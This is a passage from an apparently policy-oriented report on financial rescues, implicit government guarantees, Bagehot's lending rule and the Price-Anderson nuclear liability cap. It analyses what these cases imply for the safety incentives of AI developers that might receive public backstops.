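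Berger and colleagues found that the benefit was short-lived and may eventually have reversed, as one would expect if the new capital helps immediately and the riskier loans go bad later. They also acknowledge that their method can't detect an effect shared by all banks. If TARP led every bank to expect a rescue in the next crisis, recipients and non-recipients would both have become riskier, and comparing them would not show it.

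Duchin and Sosyura describe a German study by Berger, Bouwman, Kick and Schaeck, in which banks generally took less risk after they had been made to accept new capital. Duchin and Sosyura suggest that the results differed from those in the United States because approval for aid there was a mark of confidence, whereas the German authorities forced capital on the weakest 7% of banks and then watched them closely. The German finding would also fit with Dam and Koetter's result if banks gamble while a rescue is only a prospect and become cautious once it has arrived and supervisors are watching them.

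### How borrowing costs reveal an implicit guarantee

An implicit guarantee has no contract and no official price, but it affects the interest rate that lenders charge. Suppose lenders think a company has a 1% chance of failing this year, and that they would lose 60% of their money if it did. They need about 60 basis points of extra interest to break even. If they also think there is a 50% chance that the government would step in and repay them, they need only 30. The saving is

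chance of failure × chance of rescue × share of the loan lost without a rescue = 1% × 50% × 60% = 0.3%, or 30 basis points.

Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2014), in *The End of Market Discipline?*, estimated the actual saving for the largest US financial institutions by comparing their bond yields with those of smaller ones, after adjusting for risk and other differences. It averaged about 30 basis points a year between 1990 and 2012. For a bank with $500 billion of uninsured debt, 30 basis points is worth

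0.003 × $500 billion = $1.5 billion a year.

In 2009, the advantage was more than 100 basis points, which would be worth over $5 billion a year to the same bank. Acharya and colleagues estimated that the total for all the institutions they considered too big to fail was about $30 billion a year on average and more than $150 billion in 2009. These sums are the estimated value of the protection to the firms, not money the government paid out.

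Large companies might borrow cheaply for other reasons, such as having bonds that are easier to trade and businesses that are often more diversified. Acharya and colleagues therefore also looked at how strongly yields respond to risk. Lenders who expect to bear the losses will charge a company much more when it becomes riskier, while lenders who are sure of a rescue have no reason to. A 2016 version of the paper reported the following results, using a standard measure of how far a company is from default.

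| Type of company | Fall in borrowing cost when a mid-sized company becomes safer by one standard deviation | Fall when one of the largest companies does |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 105 basis points | 21 basis points |
| Non-financial | 56 basis points | 49 basis points |

Lenders to the largest financial firms gave little weight to risk, while lenders to the largest companies in other industries gave it almost as much weight as lenders to mid-sized ones did, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Events in 2008 support the same reading. Large financial firms' borrowing costs rose more than small firms' did when the government let Lehman Brothers fail, and fell more after the TARP rescue.

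The method shows what lenders believed, but a bank that can borrow cheaply doesn't have to take more risk. Acharya and colleagues also found that large institutions' borrowing costs responded less to changes in their risk than other institutions' did, which is closer to evidence about banks' behaviour.

### Whether the guarantee faded after 2008

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 partly to end rescues of large financial firms. The act created a process for winding up a failing firm without a taxpayer bailout. In the 2014 and 2016 versions of their paper, Acharya and colleagues found that passing the law had done little to change investors' expectations. They revised that view in 2022, using data up to 2020, and found that after 2012 lenders to large financial firms were as sensitive to risk as lenders to small ones. Both results could hold if investors began to believe in the reform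 only once regulators put it into practice.

*Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations* (2017) also reported a decline. Expectations of a bailout peaked after the interventions that followed Lehman's failure, then returned to their pre-crisis level once the Dodd-Frank reforms began. Some expectation of a bailout remained, and lenders still paid less attention to risk at some of the most important institutions.

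The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, examined bank holding companies with more than $500 billion in assets in *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014). According to American Banker's *GAO report finds large bank subsidy diminished*, a GAO official testifying on the report said that the largest banks' advantage in borrowing costs might have shrunk or even reversed since the crisis. The official added, however, that large banks could again borrow more cheaply than small ones when credit risk was high. Several investors told GAO that they found the new process for winding up failing firms credible, while others doubted that it would work if several large firms failed at once.

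The advantage could come back even if lenders' expectations of a rescue don't change. Under the formula above, if lenders see a 50% chance of rescue and the chance of failure rises from 1% to 4%, the saving rises from 30 basis points to 120. A small saving in calm markets may therefore mean only that failure looks unlikely. The finding that lenders now respond to risk is better evidence than the smaller saving that they have become less confident of a rescue. However, there was no banking crisis on the scale of 2008 in the years after 2012 to test what investors believed.

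### What carries over to AI developers

The formula applies to any borrower, and it implies that even a small chance of rescue can save a risky company a lot of money. Suppose lenders think an AI developer has a 10% chance of failing this year, and a 10% chance that the government would repay them if it did. If they would otherwise lose 60% of their money, the chance of rescue lowers the developer's borrowing costs by 60 basis points, twice the average that Acharya and colleagues estimated for large financial institutions. On $50 billion of debt, that is $300 million a year. Acharya and colleagues' results for non-financial companies are a reason not to assume that lenders to AI companies expect such a rescue.

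Duchin and Sosyura's finding about hidden risk probably applies to AI developers too. The approved banks met the ratios that regulators watched while adding risk that those ratios didn't measure. A developer that accepted a borrowing limit in return for public support could similarly add risk by signing long leases on data centres, unless the leases counted as debt under the limit.

The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. Bank customers can withdraw their deposits at any time, so a rumour can cause a run that brings down a healthy bank. A guarantee prevents some of these runs, which partly offsets the added risk. An AI developer has no depositors, so it gains less from this protection. Every estimate described here also comes from firms whose borrowing was already limited, and a guarantee could have a larger effect on a developer that can borrow as much as lenders will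 give it. On the other hand, a developer that relies on its shareholders' money has less to gain from a promise to lenders than a bank, which runs mostly on borrowed money.

Trout cites research finding that insurers in the US terrorism insurance programme were less careful than insurers abroad. This suggests that public cover can weaken care outside banking, in an industry without depositors or bank runs. But the research concerns how insurers managed their own exposure to losses. It doesn't show whether the owners of insured buildings hired fewer guards, which would be a closer parallel to an AI developer cutting back on safety.

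Studies of guaranteed banks measure the chance that a borrower defaults or a bank runs out of capital. None of them measures how carefully a company guards against physical damage or cyberattacks. Losses from reckless lending also usually appear in a bank's accounts within a few years, whereas an AI developer could skip safety tests for many years before an accident revealed the risk. Even a precise estimate of how guarantees changed banks' lending would therefore not show how much less an AI company would spend on safety if it had a government backstop.

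## Bagehot's rule and the terms of past rescues

A government that decides to help a failing company has to choose what to ask for in return. The best-known advice on this comes from *Lombard Street* (1873), a book about the London money market by Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*. Bagehot advised lending freely in a panic, at a high rate, against good collateral (property the lender can take if the borrower doesn't repay).

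### What Bagehot recommended

The Bank of England was then a private company, but it held the country's only large reserve of spare cash. In a panic, everyone wants cash at once and other lenders stop lending. According to Bagehot, at the worst point of the 1866 panic nobody could borrow as much as £50,000 of new money from other lenders, even against British government bonds. A sound merchant who couldn't renew a loan would default, and the merchant's creditors might then default too.

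Bagehot gave two rules for stopping a panic. The Bank of England should lend only "at a very high rate of interest", and at that rate it should lend as much as people asked for to anyone with good security. Bagehot meant security that lenders commonly accept and can easily sell in ordinary times. Prices during a panic are a poor guide because fear has pushed them down. Bagehot complained that the Bank probably wouldn't lend against railway bonds, which many people thought safer than some of the securities it did accept.

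The Bank of England did not have to lend against bad security. Bagehot thought that turning away unsound firms would not make a panic worse, because they were few and did not want to draw attention to themselves. The lender can therefore judge the collateral without working out whether each borrower is solvent, and it refuses firms that have no good collateral left to pledge.

### Why the rate should be high

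Many economists have read the high rate as a punishment that discourages banks from taking risks. Humphrey lists "penalty rates" among the classic principles in *Lender of Last Resort* (1989), and the European Central Bank's agreement on emergency lending uses the same phrase. But Goodhart points out in *Myths about the lender of last resort* (1999) that Bagehot never called the rate a penalty.

Bagehot's stated reasons for the high rate concern behaviour during the panic. It would act as "a heavy fine on unreasonable timidity", deterring people from borrowing just in case and so protecting the Bank's reserve for those who needed the money. Bagehot wanted the Bank to raise the rate early, before frightened firms had taken the cash.

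Elsewhere in the book, Bagehot gives another reason for the high rate. Britain was on the gold standard, and it persuaded foreigners to keep their gold in London. Laidler (2002), in *Two Views of the Lender of Last Resort*, notes that Bagehot tied the high rate directly to gold leaving the country, which supports Goodhart's reading. A modern central bank that isn't defending a gold price doesn't have this reason to charge more.

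Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini (2012) argue in *Bagehot for Beginners* that the fine was aimed mainly at banks that had cash and refused to lend it, rather than at weak borrowers. Such a bank could keep its money safely at the Bank of England, but the Bank paid no interest on deposits, so the higher its lending rate, the more the other bank gave up by not lending. On this reading, the high rate was meant to bring private lenders back into the market.

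This reading fits Bagehot's words better than the traditional one. A high rate might still deter recklessness, but that claim needs separate support because Bagehot's stated reasons don't establish it.

Goodhart and Lastra (2023) argue in *Lender of Last Resort and Moral Hazard* that strict penalties can defeat the purpose of emergency lending, because a bank that expects a high charge and bad publicity will put off asking until it is nearly ruined. They suggest charging only slightly more than the normal market rate for about a month and keeping the loan secret. After that, the rate would rise by perhaps one percentage point, and the central bank would eventually disclose the loan. A bank that was only short of cash should have repaid by then.

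### Moral hazard before Bagehot

The banker and member of Parliament Henry Thornton had described the danger of moral hazard seventy years earlier. In an 1802 passage that Humphrey quotes, Thornton warned that if the Bank of England relieved every distress caused by the rashness of country banks, it "might encourage their improvidence". He thought relief should be neither so generous that it spared badly run banks the consequences of their mistakes nor so slow that it damaged everyone else. He also foresaw the too-big-to-fail argument, remarking that "every distressed person whose affairs are large" was sure to plead the general interest.

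Refusing all help also creates moral hazard. Thornton, in *An Enquiry into the Nature and Effects of the Paper Credit*, observes that a general panic ruins prudent traders along with reckless ones. Bankruptcy then looks like bad luck and carries less shame, so people fear it less. Stopping the panic while letting the reckless firm fail keeps the distinction between prudent and reckless traders clear.

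The Bank of England did this in 1866. Overend, Gurney was the largest of London's bill brokers, firms that traded short-term business debts and financed themselves with money that banks could withdraw quickly. The Bank had lent heavily to the brokers in the panic of 1857. Its directors then worried that the brokers were keeping too little cash because they expected more help, so in 1858 the Bank restricted the brokers' access to loans. According to *The demise of Overend Gurney* (Sowerbutts, Schneebalg and Hubert, 2016), both *The Banker* and *The Economist* doubted that the Bank would keep to the restriction if a large firm got into trouble.

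Overend, Gurney turned to riskier lending, including to shipping companies and ironworks, and was soon losing about £500,000 a year. Sowerbutts and colleagues suggest that the 1858 restriction may have contributed, because holding more cash made the firm's ordinary business less profitable. Poor management was another cause. The firm eventually owed £4 million to £5 million more than its assets were worth. It asked the Bank for help on 9 May 1866, but the Bank refused because the firm was insolvent. The firm stopped paying its debts the next day.

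The Bank then lent to almost everyone else. It made £13 million in new loans within a few days, more than twice the reserve it had started with, and raised its rate to 10%. It needed the government's help to keep lending. The panic passed, but the refusal had done damage that a government facing a similar choice today might not accept.

Bignon and colleagues used the Bank's records to test whether its growing readiness to lend had encouraged recklessness. Close to 100 of its London borrowers failed to make good on bad debts in the year after the panic of 1825. By 1873, such failures had almost disappeared. Bignon and colleagues attribute this decline to stricter standards, since any firm that brought a bad debt to the Bank had to cover the loss or lose access to future loans. The finding shows that a central bank can lend generously without losing much money, but it is weaker evidence about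 moral hazard in the wider market, because a firm could take large risks that never appeared on the Bank's books, as Overend, Gurney did.

### The terms of modern rescues

Modern governments have seldom followed Bagehot closely. They have helped insolvent companies as well as sound ones, and have often charged low rates.

| Rescue | Who was protected | Who lost | What the government demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
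| AIG, 2008 | Lenders and trading partners | Shareholders, left with about a fifth of the company | A high interest rate, collateral, a 79.9% stake and a new chief executive |
| Bank capital programme, 2008–2009 | Depositors, lenders and most of the shareholders' investment | Shareholders, slightly, because the state gained rights to buy shares | Dividends, limits on pay and limits on payments to shareholders |
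| General Motors and Chrysler, 2009 | Many workers, suppliers and customers | Shareholders, many lenders, dealers and some accident victims | Bankruptcy, labour concessions and shares in the new companies |
| Airlines, 2020–2021 | Workers, lenders and shareholders | Taxpayers, who paid for large grants | No layoffs, no dividends or share buybacks for a time, and limits on executive pay |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | All depositors | Shareholders, bondholders and senior managers | A special charge on other banks to cover the cost |

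**AIG** came closest to paying a penalty rate. The insurer had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage investments and could not raise the cash it owed them. In September 2008, the Federal Reserve offered to lend it up to $85 billion for two years at 8.5 percentage points above Libor, then the standard rate for loans between banks. AIG also had to pay 8.5% on any of that money it hadn't borrowed.

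These terms lasted less than two months. In November, the government cut the margin from 8.5 points to 3, gave AIG five years to repay, and put in $40 billion of new capital, because the original loan was weakening the company. AIG's trading partners, including several large banks, received full value on contracts that might have paid much less if AIG had gone bankrupt. The harsh treatment of shareholders therefore gave those partners no reason to choose more carefully whom to deal with next time.

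Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the insurer's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued over the 79.9% stake. In 2015, a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand shares in return for a loan. The judge awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless. In 2017, an appeals court held that any claim belonged to AIG, not Starr, and threw out the ruling without deciding whether the Federal Reserve could legally take the shares.

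The **bank capital programme** had easier terms. The Treasury bought preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and usually carry no vote. The dividend was 5% a year, rising to 9% after five years. The Treasury also received warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares later at a set price, covering shares worth 15% of its investment. The government charged Goldman Sachs much less than a private investor had weeks earlier, when Warren Buffett's company invested $5 billion in the bank for a 10% dividend and warrants covering another $5 billion of shares.

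Congress tightened the limits on bonuses in February 2009 and let banks repay early. In June, ten large banks repaid $68 billion, and several had made clear they wanted to escape the restrictions. Pay limits can therefore speed up repayment. But the limits end once a bank repays, while any belief that the government would rescue it again may last much longer. The programme as a whole earned taxpayers a profit, though this doesn't show that it charged enough for the risk. The earlier comparison of approved and refused banks suggests that a profitable rescue can still encourage risk-taking.

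The US government used bankruptcy as part of its rescue of **General Motors and Chrysler**. Public money kept the factories running while each company sold its useful operations to a new company and left many debts behind. Chrysler's secured lenders, who had first claim on its assets, received about 29 cents on the dollar. General Motors' bondholders got 10% of the new company, plus warrants, and its old shareholders got nothing. The Treasury took about 61% of the new General Motors. It put roughly $80 billion into the car industry overall and recovered about $70 billion.

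In the General Motors rescue, the new company accepted liability for accidents that happened after the sale, even in older cars. People who had already been hurt generally had to claim against the old company, along with its other unpaid creditors. A rescue can therefore save a business, including an AI developer, without compensating the people it has injured, unless the government requires compensation.

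The **airlines** received the easiest terms. In the first round of aid for wages, large airlines got about 70% of the money as grants and the rest as loans at 1% interest for the first five years. The Treasury took warrants covering shares worth 10% of the loans. No airline caused the pandemic, so this resembles the rescue from outside shocks that Levy Yeyati and Cordella thought could make banks more careful. But the airlines had decided how much to borrow and how much cash to hold before the shock. A rescue that leaves shareholders with almost no losses gives airlines little reason to borrow less or hold more cash next time.

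At Silicon Valley Bank, about nine-tenths of deposits were above the $250,000 limit for deposit insurance. The government protected them all anyway, arguing that losses could set off runs elsewhere. The bank's owners lost their investment, but its large depositors, many of them technology companies, learned that they could keep millions of dollars in a risky bank without losing any of it.

The Federal Reserve also opened a lending programme for other banks, which Goodhart and Lastra describe as an addition to its normal lending. It lent against government bonds at their face value, although rising interest rates had cut their market price, and charged only 0.1 percentage points above a market benchmark. By late 2023, banks could borrow from the programme and deposit the money at the Federal Reserve at a higher interest rate than they paid on the loan. The Federal Reserve raised the programme's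 lending rate in January 2024 to stop this. Bagehot had recommended a high rate partly to keep away borrowers who didn't need the money.

### What US law now allows

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allows the Federal Reserve to lend outside the banking system, but only in "unusual and exigent circumstances" and normally only with the votes of five members of its board. In 2008, for the first time since the 1930s, the Federal Reserve used this power to lend to financial firms that were not banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020). At that time, the law allowed a loan to a single company, such as AIG.

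The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 barred the Federal Reserve from setting up an emergency lending programme to save one specific company from bankruptcy. According to the text of the law published by the Federal Reserve, emergency loans must now go through a programme with "broad-based eligibility" that the Treasury secretary has approved in advance. The collateral must be sufficient to protect taxpayers from losses, and borrowers must be unable to get adequate credit from other banks. The Federal Reserve must also tell Congress within seven days who received the money and on what terms.

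Detailed rules followed in 2015. The interest rate must include a premium that encourages borrowers to repay once markets recover, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Issues Final Rule on Emergency Lending* (2015). Officials can't get around the ban on single-company rescues by grouping several chosen failing firms in one programme, according to a Federal Reserve memo (2015). A programme must also be open to at least five firms.

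Insolvent companies can't borrow, but the act defines insolvency narrowly, as being in bankruptcy or a similar legal process. A company could owe far more than it owns and still not count as insolvent. So the 2015 rules also exclude firms that have generally failed to pay undisputed debts over the previous 90 days, and any firm that the Federal Reserve judges to be insolvent, as the Federal Reserve (2015) explained in a letter. If an AI developer was still paying its bills, the decision would depend on the Federal Reserve's judgement, and therefore on a forecast of the developer's revenue.

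The Federal Reserve could still help a developer indirectly. In 2020, it set up programmes under section 13(3) to buy the bonds of large companies and to lend to mid-sized ones, many of them outside finance. In a wider panic, a similar programme could support the bonds of many technology companies, including those that own data centres. It would have to serve the whole market, so a single developer would not qualify if it had lost its investors' confidence while others could still borrow.

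Dodd-Frank's process for winding up failing firms covers only financial companies. An insolvent AI developer would go through ordinary bankruptcy unless Congress passed a law to help it or a federal agency already had the money and authority to do so. Congress has rescued individual companies before, guaranteeing up to $250 million of loans to the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 and up to $1.5 billion for Chrysler under a law signed in January 1980. Chrysler's workers, lenders and other partners had to contribute about $2 billion in concessions and new money.

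Governments can also get around legal limits in a crisis. When a bill to help the car companies failed in the Senate in December 2008, the Bush administration lent them money from the fund that Congress had created for financial institutions. Dodd-Frank makes a quick rescue by the Federal Reserve much harder, but it doesn't stop a government from looking for money elsewhere.

### Applying the rule to an AI developer

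Bagehot's rule works best when a borrower has assets that will recover their value once the panic ends. Private lenders already accept AI chips as collateral, which is some evidence that the chips qualify. In 2023, for example, the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. But such loans also rely on customers' contracts to rent the computing power, and those contracts may be worth little if the customers are in trouble too.

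Chips also lose value quickly, even in calm markets. Suppose a developer bought $10 billion of chips that lose 30% of their value each year. After two years, the chips would be worth $4.9 billion. By then, the developer would owe almost $6.3 billion on a two-year emergency loan of $5 billion at 12% interest, more than the chips would cover. The government could safely lend only about $3.9 billion. If demand for AI had collapsed, the chips would be worth even less, and their price would not recover once the panic passed.

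Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers, are even harder to lend against. They can be very valuable to a company with the staff and computers to run them, but few such companies exist, and a rival may prefer its own model. A better model could make the weights obsolete within months, and a leak could quickly destroy most of their sale value. Bagehot suggested that lenders value collateral at its ordinary market price, but weights have no such price. The government might also block a sale to the highest bidder for security reasons.

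The developer may be insolvent rather than temporarily short of cash. Goodhart and Lastra argue that even a bank usually runs short because other lenders suspect it is insolvent. An AI company has no depositors to start a run, so if it can't borrow, its investors have probably lowered their forecasts of its revenue. But a developer with steady customers could run out of cash if bond markets closed just as a large debt fell due, and a short-term loan against good collateral would then make sense.

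For a company close to insolvency, a high rate can turn a possible recovery into a failure. Suppose a developer already owes $36 billion and needs to borrow another $20 billion for two years, after which the whole company will be worth $60 billion. At 4% interest, it would owe $21.6 billion on the new loan, and its owners would have $2.4 billion left after its debts were paid. At 12%, it would owe $25.1 billion on the new loan and be $1.1 billion short. The higher rate would improve the government's return on paper, but the company could not pay all its debts. AIG's experience suggests that officials would probably reduce the rate.

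Taking shares instead avoids this problem, because a company doesn't go bankrupt for failing to pay its shareholders. It also makes the owners pay for the rescue. But the government would bear the loss if the company failed anyway, so it would be making an investment rather than the safe loan Bagehot had in mind.

### Whether a high rate would make a developer safer

A developer that expects to pay dearly for emergency cash has a reason to keep more cash of its own. If it thinks there is a 10% chance each year of needing $20 billion for a year, and the emergency rate is 8 percentage points above normal, its expected extra cost is

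10% × 8% × $20 billion = $160 million a year.

That might persuade it to borrow less or sign fewer leases. It does much less for safety. Take the earlier $300 million precaution, which lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident by 0.5 percentage points. Even if every accident would force the developer to take the emergency loan, avoiding the extra interest would be worth only

0.5% × 8% × $20 billion = $8 million a year.

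A high rate on emergency loans can even weaken a company's incentive to avoid insolvency. Castiglionesi and Wagner (2012), in *Turning Bagehot on His Head*, show that the usual case for penalty rates depends on banks always staying solvent. Suppose a government lets a company fail if it is insolvent but lends to it if it is only short of cash. A high rate leaves the owners with less after a cash shortage, so they gain less from precautions that would keep a bad year from becoming an insolvency. If they would have $10 billion left after an ordinary emergency loan and $8.4 billion after an expensive one, the high rate reduces that gain by $1.6 billion. But it also gives them more reason to avoid running short of cash at all.

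How much of their shares the owners lose matters much more. To the owners of a developer worth $60 billion, the same precaution is worth $300 million a year if they expect no rescue and nothing if they expect a free one. It is worth about $240 million if they expect to lose 79.9% of their shares, the portion AIG's owners lost, and the full $300 million if they expect to lose everything while the government protects only customers.

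These figures assume that the owners believe the terms will hold. AIG's shareholders never got the 79.9% stake back, but the interest rate on its rescue loan fell within two months. An owner who has seen that may expect to negotiate, especially if the government needs the company's staff to keep its systems running safely.

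## The Price-Anderson Act and nuclear operators' incentives

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 protects the owners of US nuclear power plants from the damages they would owe the public after a serious accident, whereas emergency loans protect a company and its lenders when money runs out. The Act is still in force, and several AI proposals borrow from it. It sets what operators would pay after an accident, but its effect on safety is much harder to establish.

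### Why the industry wanted a cap

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but the companies couldn't buy enough insurance. A major accident was unlikely, but it could lead to claims far larger than any policy on the market, and the plant's owner would have had to pay the rest. Insurers had few reactors to spread the risk across and no record of accidents to base premiums on. They formed pools, in which many insurers each took a share of every policy, and together could offer $60 million of cover.

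According to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report that Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) drafted for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, power companies and equipment suppliers said they would probably stay out of the industry without a limit on liability. The companies had an obvious reason to say this, since a limit would protect them, but insurance was in fact scarce.

The 1957 Act required plants to carry $60 million of private insurance, promised $500 million of federal money on top, and freed the industry from any liability above the $560 million total (about $5 billion in 2019 prices). Lawmakers expected this help for an infant industry to last ten years, according to a Cato Institute article by the economist Anthony Heyes (2002). Congress has kept renewing it. The latest extension, passed in 2024, runs to the end of 2065, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder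 on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

### How the layers work now

Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. The $500 million is a lifetime total for the site, according to the pool, so payments for one accident reduce the coverage left for another.

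If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all large reactors share the excess by paying retrospective premiums, which are insurance payments collected only after a member of the pool has an accident. Owners owe at most about $158 million per reactor, so the 95 participating reactors add about $15 billion in coverage. If a court finds that claims may exceed even that, owners must pay up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

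The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion, which is also the cap on the industry's liability for one accident. The cap falls by about $166 million whenever a reactor leaves the pool. Owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, which protects them from a sudden bill but may mean victims wait for their money.

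Here is how the system would pay for two accidents, one doing $5 billion of damage to the public and the other $40 billion.

| | $5 billion accident | $40 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own insurance | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | $4.5 billion | $15 billion |
| The extra 5% | Nothing | $0.75 billion |
| Damage above the cap | Nothing | About $23.7 billion |
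| Bill for each reactor in the pool | About $47 million | About $166 million |
| Time needed to collect the premiums | About 2 years | More than 6 years |

The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same premium per reactor as every other owner. If it owns only that reactor, it pays about 1% of the damage from the $5 billion accident and about 0.4% from the $40 billion one. The shared pool therefore weakens the owner's incentive to prevent even accidents whose damage stays below the cap.

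The cap would be higher if several reactors failed together, as they did at Fukushima in 2011. The Congressional Research Service calculates a limit of $47.8 billion if three reactors failed at one US site, because operators in the pool would owe premiums for each failed reactor.

### Whether the government pays the third layer

For large reactors, the Act does not commit the government to paying whatever the industry doesn't, though people often describe this as the Act's third layer. The government once promised $500 million per accident, but Congress designed that promise to shrink.

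In 1965, Congress decided that each extra dollar of private insurance would reduce the federal indemnity by a dollar. Ten years later, it created the retrospective premiums, initially up to $5 million per reactor. When the Commission licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the premiums could raise $400 million. Private insurance had reached $160 million by then, so the industry could cover the whole $560 million, leaving nothing for the federal indemnity to cover. Congress raised the maximum premium to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, and it has since risen with inflation.

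For damages above the cap, victims have only a promise that Congress will act. The 1975 law committed Congress to review any accident that exceeds the cap and take "whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" to protect the public. In 1988, Congress added the goal of "full and prompt compensation" and a procedure for drawing up a plan. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Congress could use taxes, charge the industry or pay only part of the claims. In the $40 billion accident, Congress would decide after the disaster who bears the remaining $23.7 billion.

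The possibility that Congress will pay resembles the implicit guarantees that banks have, except that here the victims have reason to expect help. The operator's incentives are the same whether Congress pays or the victims go uncompensated, because the operator doesn't owe the money.

The government still indemnifies some smaller or public facilities. It covers reactors below 100 megawatts for damage above their required insurance, up to a total of $560 million, and university reactors for damage above $250,000. It also bears the liability of contractors who run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion per accident. Europe has a clearer government layer. Under the Paris Convention, private cover provides at least €700 million, and public money adds at least €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from member states jointly, according to *Unbounded Harms,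 Bounded Law* (2026).

### What operators gave in return

In exchange for the cap, operators must carry the insurance and join the pool as a condition of their licence, and they must pay for accidents that other companies may have caused. The Act channels claims to the operator and also covers anyone else who might be liable, such as the reactor's designer or a maintenance contractor. Victims therefore don't have to work out which company was at fault. But a designer whose faulty valve causes a meltdown pays no damages to the public, so it has less reason to check the valve.

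Finally, operators give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Since 1966, the Commission has been able to declare such an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Victims then need to prove only their injury or damage, the amount of their loss and that the radioactive material caused it. They can sue up to three years after they discover the injury and its cause, however long ago the accident happened. This protects people whose cancer takes decades to appear, although it can still be difficult to prove that radiation caused it.

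The Act creates something close to strict liability up to a cap. It also restricts punitive damages, though courts have disagreed about whether the ban applies to every accident or only to those in which the government would have to pay. An AI law that banned them for every accident would rule out Gabriel Weil's proposal to deter catastrophes by awarding punitive damages for small accidents.

### Estimates of the subsidy

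The cap saves operators the cost of insuring against larger accidents. In principle, the value of this saving is easy to define. For each possible accident above the cap, multiply its yearly probability by the damage above the cap, then add up the results. If the only such accident were one that did $100 billion of damage, with a probability of 1 in a million per reactor each year, today's cap would be worth

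(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × ($100 billion − $16.3 billion) = about $84,000 per reactor each year.

If the probability were 1 in 10,000, the cap would be worth $8.4 million. Nobody has enough experience of such accidents to say which figure is closer.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to infer accident probabilities from insurance premiums. They combined the premiums for the first $160 million of cover with the Commission's estimate of the probability of a worst-case loss, and fitted a curve to estimate the probabilities of losses in between. They estimated that the liability cap was worth $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and $22 million after the 1988 amendments raised the cap to about $7 billion. A large reactor generates roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so $22 million is a little under 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

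Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) replied that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. A factor of ten would lower the later estimate to about $2 million.

Heyes then criticised both estimates, including his own, in the Cato Institute article. The method assumes that someone at an insurance company knows the odds of a catastrophe and has set the premium to match. Heyes thought that no insurer knew those odds and called the situation "one of symmetric ignorance", in which insurers know no more than anyone else. He accepted that the true subsidy might be ten times his figure.

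The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* used engineering studies of accidents instead of premiums. It estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor each year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. But its published figures don't fit together. It assumed three accidents of about $500 billion in every 100 million years, which implies

(3 ÷ 100,000,000) × $500 billion = $15,000 a year.

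The office warned against treating its estimate as precise, and the gap between $15,000 and $600,000 is another reason for caution. Its broader conclusion depends less on the exact number, because even a subsidy of $6 million a year would add only about 1% to the cost of the electricity.

Some defenders of the Act have argued that it provides no subsidy because no accident has ever exceeded the cap. Heyes answers that if the government paid for his car insurance, it would be helping him whether or not he crashed. Heyes is right, but the subsidy estimates may still exaggerate what operators gain from the Act because they compare the cap with full insurance. Without the Act, a utility could have bought less insurance and gone bankrupt after a major accident.

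### Whether the Act weakened safety

The Price-Anderson Act's effect on how carefully owners run their reactors depends on how much more they would lose in an accident without it. A large subsidy therefore needn't make reactors much less safe, and a small one could still matter.

Suppose a utility has $10 billion in assets, including a single reactor worth $5 billion. A precaution would remove a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a meltdown that destroys the reactor and does $40 billion of damage to the public. The precaution is worth $4.5 million a year to society. If the utility had no insurance and no cap on its liability, the meltdown would bankrupt it, so the precaution would be worth $1 million a year to its owners. Under the Act, they would lose the reactor and pay a $166 million premium, so the precaution would be worth about $517,000 a year to them.

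In this example, the Act roughly halves the owners' incentive to be careful. But most of the gap between their interests and society's would exist without the Act, because a utility can't lose more than it has. Nearly all of the remaining $517,000 incentive comes from the value of the reactor, and less than $17,000 comes from the expected premium.

The federal government's original indemnity did not restore operators' lost incentive to run reactors carefully. Trout notes that the government set the indemnity fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller reactor, but not by running it more safely. Retrospective premiums have the same flaw, because operators owe as much for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one.

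The worst US nuclear accident happened under the Act in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to legal and other expenses. This was well within the site's own insurance, so the Act's liability cap saved the owners nothing. The owners also faced a clean-up that took about 12 years and cost around $973 million. The accident alone doesn't show whether the cap had made them less careful.

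Better evidence would come from comparing similar reactors with and without a liability cap, but US commercial reactors have always had one. When the City of Toronto and others challenged a similar Canadian law in court in the 1990s, the economist Ralph Winter testified about a memo from the utility Ontario Hydro. Winter thought the memo showed that the company had some discretion over safety even under regulation, and that it looked for cheaper alternatives to safety spending. He concluded that the cap made an accident more likely, but said he couldn't estimate by how much.

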